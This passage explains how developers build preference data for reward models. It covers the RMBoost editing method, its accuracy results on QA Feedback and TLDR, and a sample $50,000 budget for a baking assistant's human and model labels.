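A judge is more likely to mislabel a pair when it has to weigh several qualities at once. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by choosing the label first. A language model writes one response, and the developer decides whether the next should be better or worse. The model then reads the first response and writes the second, following instructions about which qualities to change. For example, it might make the advice about cold dough worse by leaving out how to tell when the dough is ready.

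Even occasional mislabelling can distort the data. Suppose 99% of people prefer response A to response B, and a judge records the wrong winner 10% of the time. Response B then wins in

$$0.99\times0.1+0.01\times0.9=10.8\%$$

of the labels, almost 11 times as often as it should. RMBoost removes much of this error, but its second response is no longer one the model would ordinarily write. Shen and colleagues measure the shift with the ratio

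$$w=\frac{P(y_2\mid x,y_1,l,I)}{P(y_2\mid x)}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses to context $x$, $l$ is the preset label and $I$ is the editing instruction. A value of 1 means that the instruction didn't change the probability of that response.

This analysis treats a judge's mistakes as random, so it doesn't cover a judge that consistently favours long answers. RMBoost can introduce a similar bias itself, because a model asked to improve an answer may add its own habits along with better content. The chosen responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones, though this gap was closer to the one in human-labelled data than a rival method's gap was. Deliberate mistakes may also be easier to recognize than natural ones, which would give the reward model another shortcut. Shen and colleagues compared response lengths but did not test whether the reward models had learned such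 biases.

Reward models were tested on how well they predicted held-out human choices in two datasets. QA Feedback has 14,982 human-labelled training pairs for factual questions, and TLDR has 92,534 for summaries of Reddit posts. In the table, "ordinary AI labels" means that a language model judged two finished responses.

| Reward model and dataset | Human labels only | RMBoost only | Human labels and RMBoost | Human and ordinary AI labels |
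|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1, QA | 63.7% | 61.3% | 68.0% | 61.3% |
| Gemini Nano-2, QA | 67.6% | 60.6% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| PaLM 2-XXS, QA | 70.3% | 64.1% | 75.0% | 64.1% |
| Gemini Nano-1, TLDR | 74.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini Nano-2, TLDR | 80.5% | 73.4% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| PaLM 2-XXS, TLDR | 71.5% | 66.8% | 72.7% | 70.3% |

Training on RMBoost data alone gave lower accuracy than training on human labels in every row, but adding RMBoost data to human labels always raised accuracy. The gain can't come only from having more data, since adding ordinary AI labels always lowered accuracy. The test somewhat favours human training data, because the held-out labels came from the same source.

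When the instructions omitted the list of qualities and called only for a good or bad response, the first row's combined score fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, which removed the whole gain. A developer must therefore know in advance which qualities matter. The same editing technique can target a known habit, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterexamples.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $50,000 to build preference data for an assistant that helps home bakers. The assumed prices are $1 for a human label, one cent for a model's label or response, two cents for an edited response, and $3 for a person to write the user's side of a conversation. The $1 figure is the low end of Lambert's estimate for a human label, though the Skywork team puts its own at $0.10 to $0.70.

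| Purchase | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 contexts from paid bakers, added to 17,000 from public logs | $9,000 | Mostly judgment |
| Four responses to each of the 20,000 contexts | $800 | Evidence for asking for varied answers; judgment on the number |
| 10,000 edited responses that separate known habits from quality | $200 | Evidence for the method; judgment on the number |
| Human labels for 20,000 pairs | $20,000 | Evidence for guided labelling; judgment on the number |
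| Model labels for the other 100,000 pairs | $1,000 | Evidence for using human-checked examples |
| An audit of 1,000 matched pairs, each judged by five people | $5,000 | Judgment |
| Reserve for a second round | $14,000 | Judgment |

Each context has four responses, which form six pairs, for a total of 120,000 pairs. People label one-sixth of them. Labelling all the pairs by hand would cost $120,000, while having models do it would cost $1,200.

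Paying for contexts has the weakest support. Ivison and colleagues found that the source of prompts affects what a model learns, but no trial here compares paid and free contexts with everything else held the same. Paying bakers is still sensible if public logs contain few follow-up questions about failed loaves.

For ordinary baking questions, the developer could use negatively correlated sampling to get more varied answers. For food safety questions, Wang and colleagues' results support taking both responses from the assistant itself and having a reward model choose between them. In both cases, the developer should not have one model write all the chosen responses and another write all the rejected ones without first checking how their styles differ.

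People should label the pairs that depend on taste, such as how much detail a beginner wants, and a sample of the pairs on which the model judges disagree. The Skywork results support giving these labellers written criteria and search tools. Models can label most of the pairs that have a checkable answer. The Skywork team's combined panel of model judges beat the team's best reward model on two benchmarks of correctness, though that reward model did better on tests of human preference.

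The edited responses cost little, but they only work against habits the developer has already noticed. The audit is meant to find others, and the reserve is for buying new pairs to correct them. Changing the data seems a better use of the money than relying on a reward model designed to resist irrelevant features, since each of the three such models in the keyword experiments either let the keyword spread or held back quality.

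Delta learning matched a much more expensive recipe without any human labels, so a developer who cares only about benchmark averages could reasonably buy far fewer of them. Lambert also recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human feedback later. He notes that nobody has studied whether human data gives finer control over a model's personality, so the case for spending $20,000 on human labels is weaker for tone than for accuracy. If labels cost $10 each, that money would buy only 2,000, and most would be better used as examples and checks for the model judges than as training pairs.
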